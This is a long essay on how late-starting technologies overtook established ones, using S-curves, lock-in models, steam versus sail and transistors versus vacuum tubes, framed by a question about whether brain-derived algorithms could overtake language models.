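# When late-starting technologies overtook established ones, and what the record implies for brain-derived AI

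## How one technology overtakes another, and why a head start may or may not last

Technology substitution occurs when one technology replaces another that does the same job on a different principle, as steamships replaced sailing ships. Both sides of a dispute about artificial intelligence now cite the history of such replacements. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, learn first to predict text and then go through further training. They are far ahead of every other route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work without human help. Some researchers still expect a brain-derived algorithm, an undiscovered learning method modelled on the human brain, to go further in the end because they think its ceiling is higher. They point to technologies that started decades behind and won, while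 doubters point to rivals that never caught up, or that arrived after the older technology had already done what people wanted of it.

The incumbent is the technology that dominates a use when a rival appears, and the challenger is that later rival, which serves the same use but works on a different principle. The incumbent's head start consists of better performance, more money, more people with the right skills and more supporting equipment. Whether that lead lasts depends on how much further each technology can improve, how soon, and how users choose between them in the meantime.

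### The S-curve

Most writing on the subject starts from the S-curve, which the consultant Richard Foster popularized in a 1986 book, *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. The curve plots a technology's performance against the accumulated effort put into it. Performance rises slowly while engineers are still learning how the technology works, quickly once they understand it, and slowly again as it nears its ceiling, the highest performance it can reach however much effort goes into it. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) recounts that Foster expected users to switch at the crossing point, where the challenger's performance passes the incumbent's.

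A convenient equation for such a curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

P(t) is performance at time t, and L is its ceiling. The midpoint t₀ is when performance reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The steepness k determines how fast a technology improves. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k units of time, so doubling k halves that time. The equation uses time as a proxy for effort, which works only while effort is steady, because a technology that loses its funding stops improving. Real records are also less smooth than the equation, and the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found many that move in irregular steps.

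### Performance, market share and the survival of firms

A later technology can outperform an established one, take its market, or ruin the companies that sell it, and any of these can happen without the others.

A new technology can gain market share before it performs as well as the incumbent. Clayton Christensen, a management scholar at Harvard, observed in 1997 that buyers may switch to a product that is worse on the main measure if the incumbent already gives them more than they need on that measure and the newcomer is better at something else. A niche is a small use in which the challenger is already worth having, though it is still worse overall. Market share can also lag behind performance. An electric car that beats a gasoline car on the test track is of limited use without charging stations. Such stations are complements, things a user needs alongside a technology to benefit from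 it. Adner and Kapoor explain the pace of replacement by weighing missing complements against the room left for improving the incumbent.

Once a substitution is under way, though, shares tend to follow a regular path. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed that the ratio of the challenger's share to the incumbent's grows at a constant rate:

f / (1 − f) = exp(2a(t − t₀))

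Here f is the challenger's share of the market, 1 − f is the incumbent's, t₀ is the date at which each has half, and a sets the speed of the takeover. The logarithm of the ratio f/(1 − f) plotted against time is a straight line with slope 2a, so a few early readings are enough to draw the rest. Going from a 10 percent share to a 90 percent share raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes about 4.4/(2a) years. Fisher and Pry called this the takeover time.

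*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) reproduces their list of 17 substitutions. In steelmaking, open-hearth furnaces took 42 years to take over from the Bessemer process, and basic oxygen furnaces then took 10.5 years to take over from open hearths. In terms of the equation, the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's grew by about 11 percent a year in the first case and about 52 percent in the second. Most of the substitutions on the list fit the line closely. The main exceptions involve synthetic rubber, where a large effort during the Second World War sped up the change.

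The rule concerns only shares, as Peterka stresses, so in a growing market the incumbent's sales can keep rising while its share falls. The list also includes only substitutions that had already begun, which leaves out challengers that never gained a foothold. One entry was partly a forecast, since Fisher and Pry published in 1971 and expected plastics to reach the halfway mark against metal in cars in 1981. A forecaster can therefore use a good fit to estimate how fast a takeover will go if it succeeds, but can learn very little from it about the odds of success.

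An established firm may or may not survive when a new technology overtakes its own. Christensen's *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) recounts how newcomers with new designs drove out most of the integrated companies that had founded the industry. His *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) attributes the newcomers' advantage to changes in a drive's architecture, the way its parts fit together, rather than in the parts themselves. But a company can also abandon its own technology in time. *Disruptive Timing*, a game-theory paper on when firms should enter a market or switch technologies, identifies conditions under which an established firm waits, lets an entrant take some of its customers, then adopts the new technology and survives alongside the entrant. Similarly, a company that now sells language models could switch to selling a brain-derived system, so its survival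 would not be evidence that language models had kept their lead.

### Leading in the end and getting there first

Overtaking a rival eventually also differs from being first to a fixed level of performance. Such a level is a threshold if it matters in itself: beating the human champion at a game, say, or reaching AGI. Two invented curves show how far apart these outcomes can lie. The incumbent has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at t = 15. The challenger has a ceiling of 300 and a midpoint at t = 35. Both have a steepness of 0.3:

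Incumbent: 100 / (1 + exp(−0.3(t − 15)))

Challenger: 300 / (1 + exp(−0.3(t − 35)))

| Time t | Incumbent | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 95.3 | 14.2 |
| 30 | 98.9 | 54.7 |
| 35 | 99.8 | 150.0 |
| 40 | 99.9 | 245.3 |

Suppose the threshold is 80. The incumbent reaches it at about t = 19.6, when the challenger is at roughly 3, or one percent of its own ceiling. The challenger reaches 80 at about t = 31.6, twelve time units later. It overtakes the incumbent near t = 32.7 and then climbs toward a ceiling three times as high. Backing the challenger from the beginning would have been right for anyone who cared about long-run leadership, but not for anyone who cared only about being first to 80.

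If the threshold is 120 instead, the incumbent never reaches it, and the challenger reaches it near t = 33.6, hardly later than it reached 80.

A higher ceiling thus determines which technology leads in the end, but it determines which reaches a threshold first only when the threshold lies above the incumbent's ceiling. (Strictly, the dividing line is the height at which the curves cross, here 99.5, just below that ceiling.) For lower thresholds, the length of the head start matters. The two technologies would tie at 80 if the challenger's midpoint came at about t = 23, which would cut the gap between the midpoints from 20 time units to 8. In the AI dispute, the ceiling of a brain-derived algorithm is therefore only part of the question. Whether AGI lies above the ceiling of language models matters just as much, as does how long the new algorithm would take to arrive and mature.

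### Lock-in

In practice, users drive much of a technology's improvement, an effect the two curves above leave out. Each buyer brings in revenue and experience, and gives other people a reason to learn the same tools, so the technology becomes more attractive to the next buyer. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

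In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must immediately and permanently choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A technology's value to an adopter is its value based on personal taste plus a bonus for each person who has already chosen it. Suppose the preferred technology is worth 10, the other is worth 7.5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone chooses the technology they prefer. Then, by chance, a few more people who prefer A arrive, so that A has five adopters and B has two. The next person prefers B, but B is now worth 10 + 2 = 12 to them and A is worth 7.5 + 5 = 12.5. They choose A, and so does everyone after them, so A's lead keeps growing.

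Lock-in is the state in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive, so that a better rival cannot displace it. With these numbers, a lead of three adopters is enough to cause lock-in, and reaching that lead takes nine adoptions on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning the whole market. A lead of one adopter raises the leader's chance to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. After lock-in, a small subsidy to the losing technology does not change the outcome, because the disadvantage it has to offset keeps growing.

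A technology can win even when a rival would have been better in the long run. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, so they choose A, and so does everyone after them. But B's payoff grows faster with use, and B would serve everyone better once more than thirty people had adopted it. Arthur suggests the automobile engine as a possible historical case. Steam and gasoline competed in the 1890s, and gasoline seems to have gained its decisive advantage between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better and larger manufacturers switched to them. Arthur cites later engineering studies to suggest that steam might have been the better choice if it had been developed equally. This is hard to check because nobody developed steam car engines that far.

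How much this protects an incumbent depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that the bonus for each new adopter never runs out. Arthur notes that if it does, as learning does near the top of an S-curve, both technologies can share the market. The model also leaves out owners and foresight, as the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. A company that owned B could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. They calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on such inducements, in the same units as the payoffs, and A's owner only 1,450. Adopters who could foresee B's later payoffs, and who expected enough others to adopt it, would choose B without any inducement.

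Their main historical evidence is the home video recorder. Sony began selling the Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA brought out VHS machines with four hours of recording time in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. The market had increasing returns, because buyers wanted a machine compatible with other people's, yet Betamax lost its lead to a rival with a feature that customers valued. However, a two-year lead in a new product is much easier to overturn than decades of accumulated equipment and skill.

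The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY layout survived although August Dvorak's was far better. In his account, Dvorak keyboards were scarce, so nobody trained on them, which kept them scarce. In a US Navy test of Dvorak's layout, production reportedly rose by about 74 percent after some training (Library of Congress, 2023), but Dvorak was then a Navy officer whose task was to speed up production. The federal government ran an experiment in 1956 and kept QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing trials and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. If those figures are right, the keyboard shows at most that lock-in can protect a slightly worse product. It is poor evidence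 about whether lock-in would hold back a challenger that could eventually triple the incumbent's performance.

### Ceilings usually become known afterwards

This would be easier to apply if people knew the ceilings, but a challenger's ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early data. Far below its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so many combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit the same points. The challenger in the table stands at 3.3 at t = 20. A different technology, with a ceiling of only 60 and a midpoint at t = 29.6, would stand at 3.2 on the same date and would have tracked it closely until then. The challenger in the table eventually reaches three times the incumbent's performance, while the other technology never catches up with the incumbent.

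Christensen's work on disk drives gives reason to doubt that an established technology's limit is easier to judge than a new one's, even though engineers can watch the older technology's progress slow. In the companion paper to Part II, also from 1992, he studied components such as recording heads and found that performance leveled off at different points for different companies. Some firms decided that a component technology was close to its limit and moved on to its successor, while others stayed with it and got far more performance out of it. The forecast could even cause the slowdown, because engineers who believe they are near a limit stop trying to improve the technology. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the older components.

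*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about young technologies by comparing two electric-car companies that both chose lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries of the day as given and built stations where drivers could swap empty ones for full ones. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla started with an expensive sports car, for buyers who cared little about price, and kept developing the battery. Between 2010 and 2018 the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 percent. Gans and colleagues infer that strategy, not physics, limits performance in the long run. Two companies that differed in many other ways are weak evidence for so general a claim. Still, anyone who had judged the technology by Better Place's results in 2012 would have greatly underestimated how far it could improve.

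Misjudging the incumbent's ceiling can lead to a wrong prediction of which technology will reach a threshold first. In the worked example, only the challenger could reach 120. Suppose engineers then find an extension, meaning a further improvement to the incumbent made after the challenger has appeared. Its gains follow a curve of the same steepness, with a midpoint at t = 28 and a ceiling of 50 points. The incumbent now reaches 120 at about t = 27.3, about six time units before the challenger.

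## Steamships over sailing ships

Steamships took most of a century to replace sailing ships, one route at a time, beginning with the shortest. Robert Fulton's steamboat was carrying passengers on the Hudson River in 1807, yet in the 1880s sailing ships still carried most of the grain that California sold to Europe. In the decades between, each technology was cheaper on some voyages, and the date when steam became cheaper depended on the distance. Fuel held steam back because a steamer had to fill part of its hold with coal, while wind was free and took up no room.

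### Rivers, mail and passengers

Steam was first used on riverboats, ferries and harbor tugs, which could carry little coal because they made short trips and refueled at the end of each one. The American ship Savannah crossed the Atlantic in 1819 with a steam engine aboard, but made most of the passage under sail. In April 1838 the Sirius and the Great Western reached New York from the British Isles a day apart, both under steam the whole way. Two years later Samuel Cunard opened a regular Atlantic service with a British government contract to carry the mail.

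Mail and passengers suited early steamers because, unlike ordinary cargo, they took up little space and paid well for speed. According to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a steamer of 1855 needed about 40 percent of its cargo space for the coal to cross the Atlantic, which made the trip unprofitable. Woods (2024) writes in *The Collier Problem* that steamers began to compete seriously for bulky cargoes such as American cotton some forty years after the first Atlantic mail steamers. During those years, mail and passenger traffic, supported by public money, gave engine builders a reason to keep improving ocean steamers.

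### Coal in place of cargo

The weight of coal a voyage needs follows from four numbers:

coal in tons = (horsepower × pounds of coal per horsepower-hour × distance) / (speed × 2,240)

The 2,240 converts pounds to British tons. A ship with a 500-horsepower engine, steaming at 8 knots (nautical miles an hour), would take 1,500 hours to cover 12,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from Britain to Australia around Africa. Its engine would deliver 750,000 horsepower-hours. At 4 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, it would burn 3 million pounds, or about 1,340 tons. At 2 pounds, it would burn about 670 tons.

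Suppose the ship can carry 2,000 tons of coal and cargo together. The first engine leaves room for 660 tons of cargo, and the second, which burns half as much coal, leaves room for 1,330. The ship can therefore carry twice as much cargo, and the coal burned per ton of cargo falls by three-quarters. On a 3,000-mile passage the same improvement helps much less, because the coal drops only from about 335 tons to 167 and the cargo rises by a tenth.

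The economic historian C. Knick Harley found the same effect in actual freight rates. In a chapter of Fischer and Panting's *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (1985), he attributes about a fifth of the fall in steamer freight rates from Bombay between 1873 and 1890 to lower coal consumption. More than half of that fifth came from the space and carrying capacity that ships gained by carrying less coal, and the rest came from the smaller fuel bill.

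Steamship owners had two ways around the problem, and neither worked well. One was to refuel along the way, but British coal was competitive with local coal in most of the world until late in the century, so the price of coal bought abroad usually included the cost of shipping it from Britain.

The other option was to slow down. Coal burned per mile rises with the square of speed, so the ship in the example could cut its consumption from 1,340 tons to about 750 by steaming at 6 knots. But the passage would then take 2,000 hours, which would raise the crew's wages and the cost of tying up an expensive ship. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) reproduces a cost model that Harley published in 1971. For a 1,000-mile voyage around 1872, a steamer at 5 knots cost more per ton-mile than a sailing ship, while one at 6 or 7 knots cost less. Steamships had to be fast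 to compete, so they needed better engines to save coal.

### Engines that burned less

Early marine engines cooled their used steam by spraying seawater into it, then fed the salty mixture back to the boiler. Salt formed a crust inside the boiler that made high pressure dangerous. To limit the crust, the crew had to keep dumping hot brine, which wasted heat. A surface condenser keeps the steam and seawater on opposite sides of metal tubes, so the steam condenses into fresh water that the boiler can reuse. Once surface condensers became common in the 1860s, boilers could safely run hotter and at higher pressure.

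Pressure matters because steam at higher pressure is hotter, and the more the steam's temperature drops as it passes through an engine, the larger the share of its heat the engine can turn into motion. But high-pressure steam has to expand a long way to give up its energy. If it does so in one cylinder, the metal cools and the next charge of steam condenses on it uselessly. A compound engine lets the steam expand partly in a small cylinder and then further in a larger one, so that neither cylinder goes through the full change of temperature. A triple-expansion engine adds a third stage.

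The compound engine was an old idea by the time it went to sea. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* traces it to Jonathan Hornblower, who built one for the Cornish mines in the 1780s and found it no more efficient than James Watt's engines. Arthur Woolf, another Cornish engineer, combined it with high-pressure steam and made it more efficient than Watt's, but gave it up in 1824 because other engineers had improved the simpler design even more. It came back in the 1850s, when the Glasgow engine builder John Elder found a customer with unusually expensive coal. The Pacific Steam Navigation Company worked the west coast of South America, and the sailing ships that brought its coal made a round trip of 19,000 miles. The company had four years of trouble with Elder's engine before it succeeded in the Valparaiso, which burned 25 percent less coal than a similar ship with a single-cylinder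 engine.

Harley's chapter in Fischer and Panting gives typical coal consumption at sea for successive dates. The last two columns of this table apply Harley's figures to the imaginary ship above, on its 12,000-mile passage:

| Date or engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Coal needed (tons) | Room for cargo (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1850s | 5 | 1,670 | 330 |
| Mid-1860s | 3.5 | 1,170 | 830 |
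| Compound engines | 2.1 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Triple expansion, 1890 | 1.5 | 500 | 1,500 |

The early savings in coal increased cargo capacity the most. Cutting consumption from 5 pounds to 3.5 multiplied the cargo by two and a half, whereas triple expansion added only about 15 percent to what a compound-engined ship could carry.

The magazine Sea History (1992) compared two Cunard liners, the Britannia of 1840 and the Bothnia, which entered service in 1874. The Bothnia was 50 percent faster and carried ten times the cargo and ten times the passengers. Its engines were almost four times as powerful, but it burned only about 1.5 times as much coal per crossing.

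### One route at a time

Harley estimated the cost of running a steamer per million cargo-ton-miles, where one cargo-ton-mile is one ton of cargo carried one mile. In the mid-1850s the cost was about £138 on a 500-mile voyage, £150 on one of 3,000 miles and £183 on one of 10,000. By the early 1870s it was £100 for 1,000 miles, £111 for 5,000 and £115 for 10,000. Steam had become cheaper on short and long voyages alike, and the longest voyage now cost 15 percent more per ton-mile than the shortest, down from about a third more.

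The 1971 model puts sail at about £106 in 1872. A straight line between Harley's figures for 1,000 and 5,000 miles reaches £106 at roughly 3,200 miles. This is a rough calculation, since sailing ships also had different costs on different routes, but it agrees with what ships were doing. Harley's chapter in Fischer and Panting combines cost estimates with records of which ships carried which goods to find the longest voyages on which steam could compete for bulk cargo:

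| Approximate date | Trade | Distance in miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay, through the Suez Canal | 6,200 |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta, through the Suez Canal | 8,200 |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 |

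These dates are for cheap, heavy goods, but steam could be worthwhile much sooner for valuable cargo. Alfred Holt, a Liverpool engineer from a rich family, sent his steamship Agamemnon to China in April 1866, when most investors thought the idea foolish. The Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, had objected to boiler pressures above 25 pounds per square inch, but Holt persuaded it to accept 60. With a compact compound engine, the Agamemnon burned about 20 tons of coal a day at 10 knots, compared with 34 to 43 for other steamers of the time. It could reach Mauritius, 8,500 miles away, on about 710 tons, while the others would have needed at least 1,200. It usually came home from the tea port of Fuzhou in 58 days. The clippers, the fast sailing ships that dominated the tea trade, averaged 123 days in 1867–68.

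The Suez Canal opened in November 1869 and cut the voyage from Britain to Bombay from about 11,500 miles to 6,200. In the previous section's terms, it was a complement that helped only the challenger, steam. Sailing ships needed a tow through the canal and then met difficult winds in the Red Sea, so they kept to the longer route around Africa. The canal set off a five-year boom in steamship building and made the compound engine, which was still expensive, worth buying for ordinary cargo ships. Harley nevertheless thinks that compound-engined steamers would have spread through the world's trades by the late 1870s without the canal. Even on the route the canal shortened most, sailing ships still made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and the neighboring province of Sind through the 1870s.

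Kaukiainen (2004) points out in *Coal and Canvas* that the gain from steam also depended on each country's wages and borrowing costs. Where sailors' wages were low and borrowing was expensive, shipowners had good reason to stay with sail for longer.

### How much faster, and how quickly the fleet changed

The best evidence on speed comes from Barcelona. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues collected nearly 70,000 ship arrivals, most with the time at sea, from a local newspaper, the Diario de Barcelona, for roughly every fifth year from 1795 to 1915. Because steamers may have worked easier routes or sailed in better months, they compared voyages from the same port and adjusted for the month, the year and the captain's surname. They found that steamers took about 70 percent less time than sailing ships.

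Owners may also have assigned steamers to the voyages where speed mattered most, which would exaggerate the difference. To allow for this, the study estimated the time saved using only the part of steam's spread that came from fuel-saving engines, which brought steam to nearby ports before distant ones. It found a saving of 61 percent. This second estimate covers only European ports from 1840 on and assumes that nothing else was changing long voyages relative to short ones. Conditions elsewhere could be quite different. The economist Luigi Pascali had earlier found a saving of only 36 percent in Canadian data.

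The Barcelona records also show that steamers' travel times varied at least as much as those of sailing ships, relative to their averages, which casts doubt on the common belief that steamers were more punctual. But because steamers' average travel time was so much shorter, a merchant waiting for one would still usually have had fewer days of uncertainty.

A ship that needs 61 percent less time can make about two and a half passages while its rival makes one, leaving out time in port. Fleet statistics measure tonnage rather than the work ships did, so they understate steam's progress. Official figures in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1913 vol 51 c1614* (1913) show 3.69 million tons of sail and 3.00 million of steam on the British register at the end of 1881. Steam tonnage passed sail around 1883. But a rule of thumb from 1880, which Woods quotes, counted one ton of steamer as three tons of sailing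 ship for carrying purposes. By that rule, the steam fleet of 1881 could already do more than twice the work of the sailing fleet.

At the end of 1912, Britain had 10.99 million tons of steamships and 0.90 million of sailing ships. The ratio of steam to sail had grown by about 9 percent a year since 1881. At that rate, steam would take about 50 years to go from a tenth of the fleet to nine-tenths, somewhat longer than the 42 years that Fisher and Pry found for open-hearth steelmaking. Steam had no deadline to meet. The world's cargo needed carrying every year, so by arriving late on the long routes, steam lost only some decades of business there.

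### Sailing ships carried the steamers' coal

A steamer bound for Asia or South America usually had to refuel on the way, and the coal waiting for it had often come by sailing ship. Coal was an ideal cargo for sail because it was heavy and cheap and did not have to arrive on a particular day. Woods quotes an estimate that P&O, a British line with routes to India and beyond, needed 170 sailing ships to carry coal for 50 steamers.

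To see how long this lasted, Woods examined lists from Lloyd's, the insurance market, of ships lost between 1900 and 1904. Of 1,813 lost sailing ships with a known cargo, 24.6 percent were carrying coal, and in 1900 coal accounted for more than 30 percent of the tonnage. Many of these coal carriers were heading for ports with known coaling stations, while steamers lost with coal aboard were mostly on trips of under 1,000 miles. Lost ships may not be typical, especially as coal can catch fire by itself on a long voyage, which would make colliers overrepresented. Some of the coal was for factories and homes. Even so, the trade was clearly still large twenty years after steam tonnage had passed sail.

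Woods goes further and argues that long-distance steam navigation would have been impossible without sailing colliers. This is plausible for the 1850s, when a steamer on a very long voyage might have burned nearly as much coal as it delivered, but less convincing for later decades. Harley estimates that in the early 1870s steam cost only about 8 percent more than sail on a 10,000-mile voyage. Steamers could therefore have hauled their own coal at a moderately higher price, and owners used sailing ships because they were cheaper. Carrying coal gave sailing-ship owners extra business but no way to stop steam, because thousands of them competed for the cargo and none could profit by refusing it.

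### Did steam make sailing ships better?

Sailing ships improved a great deal in the 19th century. A well-known theory, the "sailing ship effect", holds that an established technology improves because a new one threatens it. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan argued in *Inventing the Ship* (1935) that the steamer was partly responsible for the sailing ship's late improvement. Gerald Graham's *The Ascendancy of the Sailing Ship* (1956) describes how well sail competed with steam on long routes between 1850 and 1885, and later writers took it as support for the theory. If the effect is real and general, anyone who uses the incumbent's past progress to predict when the challenger will overtake it will pick too early a date, because the incumbent improves faster once the challenger arrives.

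John Howells reexamined the case in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (2002) and concluded that the effect is much rarer than its popularity suggests. Sailing ships improved for other reasons, including competition with one another. In *The Sailing Ship Effect* (2013), Sandro Mendonça argued that the theory fails even for sailing ships, the case it is named after, because they were already improving before steam became a serious threat on the oceans.

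The evidence on speed supports Mendonça on the timing. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite estimates that ships in the slave trade averaged 2.6 knots in 1700, 3.5 in 1800 and 5.8 in 1850. Nearly all of that gain came before steamers could compete for ocean cargo. In their own Barcelona data, sailing speeds hardly changed across the century, with or without competition from steam. But those data cover mostly small vessels on European routes, so they are weak evidence about the large ocean-going ships Graham had in mind.

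For the large ships, freight rates are more informative. The price of sending grain by sail from San Francisco fell by 4.3 percent a year between 1873 and 1890, so it roughly halved. Harley's chapter in Fischer and Panting divides the fall among its causes:

| Cause | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper ships | 1.2 |
| Larger ships | 0.9 |
| Cheaper supplies and other inputs | 0.7 |
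| Lighter hulls | 0.4 |
| Smaller crews | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.7 |

Ships became cheaper and lighter mainly because British industry was getting better at making and working iron and steel, and the yards that built metal sailing ships also built steamers. This would have helped sail even without the threat of steam. The same advances in metalworking contributed to the wider fall in transport costs, which *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (Harley, 1988) attributes to metal ships and steam power. The economist Douglass North had attributed it mainly to better organization. Smaller crews look more like a deliberate defense against steam, since they came from labor-saving rigging, but they explain less than a tenth of the fall. Larger ships might also count as a defense, but steamers were growing at the same time and for similar reasons. This evidence suggests that sail stayed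 competitive for longer mostly because of advances in an industry it shared with steam.

A later statistical study, *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022), seems at first to revive the theory. It tracked the average size of British steamships and sailing ships from 1865 to 1914. The first test assumed a simple proportional relationship and found that neither type's growth in one year helped to predict the other's in the next. The second test dropped that assumption. It sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how the chance of growth falling in each band depended on the previous year's bands for sail, steam and the British economy. In this test, steam's past growth helped to predict sail's, but sail's past growth had no statistically significant influence on steam's.

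The result is weaker than it looks because it draws on only about fifty yearly observations and the contrast between the two directions is slight. The estimated influence of sail on steam was 7.1 (standard error 4.0), just short of the usual cutoff for significance, while the influence of steam on its own later growth was 7.9 (standard error 3.7), just past it.

Average size is also a doubtful measure of improvement. Steamships took over the short routes first, and small sailing ships worked many of them. As those ships disappeared, the average size of the remaining sailing fleet would have risen even if nobody had built a better ship, which alone could make improvements in sail appear to follow those in steam. Sailing ships would also have improved after steamships if builders tried new hull materials on steamers first and then used them on sailing ships.

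### Sail after steam had won

Sailing ships kept working long after they had stopped being a good investment. A ship lasted about twenty years, and about a third of the long-run cost of running it was the ship itself, which the owner had already paid for. Freight rates could therefore fall by about a third before it made sense to lay the ship up (Harley, in Fischer and Panting). The people who built wooden ships also absorbed some of the loss. Wages in Maine's shipyards were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages in Britain and elsewhere in the United States had risen by about half.

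The Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, took away one of sail's last strongholds. Woods gives the distance from New York to Coronel, a coal port in Chile, as 8,141 miles around Cape Horn and 4,821 through the canal. In mid-1933, sailing vessels still made up 510,070 gross tons of the British register, about 4 percent of the total, according to the Otago Daily Times' *The World's Shipping* (1933).

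Gustaf Erikson, a Finnish shipowner, owned the last large fleet of ocean-going sailing ships. He bought old steel vessels for little more than scrap value and crewed them largely with young trainees. His ships carried Australian wheat to Europe, a cargo that could tolerate three or four months at sea. Thirteen big sailing ships, most of them Erikson's, made that voyage in 1939, the last season before the war.

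## Transistors over vacuum tubes

Vacuum tubes had amplified signals for four decades before a serious rival appeared. In 1906, the American inventor Lee de Forest added the electrode that made amplification possible. In December 1947, physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, got a germanium crystal to do the same job. By about 1964, American factories were selling more transistors than tubes. This takeover was much faster than steam's, and the new technology changed more along the way. A 1947 transistor could replace one tube. Chips with thousands of transistors, which nobody had predicted at the start, finally left tubes unable to catch up.

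### The cost of a hot filament

Transistors and vacuum tubes both let a small electrical signal control a larger current. A radio uses them as amplifiers, in which the larger current rises and falls with the signal. A computer uses them mostly as switches, in which the signal turns the current fully on or off.

In a vacuum tube, the current is a stream of electrons crossing an airless glass bulb. A filament heats one electrode, the cathode, until it gives off electrons, and a second electrode, the anode, attracts them. De Forest added a third electrode, the grid, between the two. A small change in the grid's voltage greatly changes how many electrons get through.

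A vacuum tube's cathode emits enough electrons only while it is hot, so the tube uses power even when it has no signal to amplify. The tube needs room for the heater, the electrodes and the vacuum around them, and it wears out, much as a light bulb does. Engineers reduced the size, power use and failure rate of tubes. During the Second World War they made tubes small and tough enough to work inside a five-inch shell after it was fired. But these tubes still needed heat, which limited how far engineers could take those reductions.

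A transistor's current flows through a solid semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts better than glass but worse than copper. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to control how it conducts. Bell first made the junction transistor in 1951. Its semiconductor crystal has three layers, and a small current into the thin middle layer, the base, controls a much larger current through all three. The crystal already contains the charges that carry the current, so the transistor needs no heater.

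AT&T had an unusual reason to pay for this research. Mervin Kelly, who ran research at Bell, wanted to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges with electronic ones. Vacuum tubes were already good enough for most radios, but according to Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor*, Kelly saw that an exchange built with them would need huge banks of hot devices, each liable to break down after a few months of constant use.

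### A poor substitute at first

Bell announced the transistor on June 30, 1948, and The New York Times reported it on page 46. The early devices added hiss to the signal, overloaded easily, and worked only at low frequencies. At first, only about 20 percent of those made were usable. Engineers also had to design new circuits, because a transistor could not simply replace a tube in an existing one.

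Early transistors were also expensive. *Transistor Transition* (Gernsback, 1953), an editorial in a radio magazine, reported that handmade transistors had first sold for about $18 and by then cost around $8. American companies sold 437 million receiving tubes, the small kind used in radios and televisions, for $304 million in 1953, according to *The radio annual* (1964). The average tube cost about 70 cents, less than a tenth as much as a transistor.

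The order in which transistors took over different uses depended largely on frequency and voltage, much as steam's progress had depended on distance. Dukat, a transistor manager at Raytheon, explained the frequency limit in *The Transistor in Industry* (1956). Charges diffused slowly across the base of a transistor, so it could not follow a signal that changed too fast. By Dukat's rule of thumb, a transistor amplified about as well as a tube only up to a fifth of its cutoff frequency, which is the frequency at which its basic current gain has fallen to 0.7 of its low-frequency value. An ordinary AM radio therefore needed transistors with cutoffs of up to about 8 megahertz, which companies could already buy. A television amplifier working at 200 megahertz needed a cutoff of around 1,000 megahertz.

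A television also had to drive its picture tube with a signal that swung by more than 100 volts. Fast transistors of the most common designs could short-circuit internally at about 10 volts. A thinner base made a transistor faster but lowered the voltage it could withstand, so engineers needed a new way of making the base to get both speed and high-voltage tolerance.

### Hearing aids and radios

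Hearing aids were a good niche for transistors because they worked at low frequencies and their owners spent heavily on batteries. In December 1952 the Sonotone Corporation announced a model in which a transistor replaced one of three tubes. Transistors cost about five times as much as comparable tubes, but Invention & Technology reports an estimate that users saved the difference on batteries within a year. Three-quarters of hearing aids contained transistors in 1953, and by 1954, 97 percent used only transistors. Annual sales meanwhile rose from 225,000 to 335,000.

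Portable radios came next, for the same reason. The Regency, the first all-transistor radio, went on sale for Christmas 1954 at $49.95. Car radio manufacturers used a transistor for the final stage, which drove the loudspeaker, and kept cheaper tubes for the rest. Radios that plugged into the wall gained little from saving power, so most continued to use tubes.

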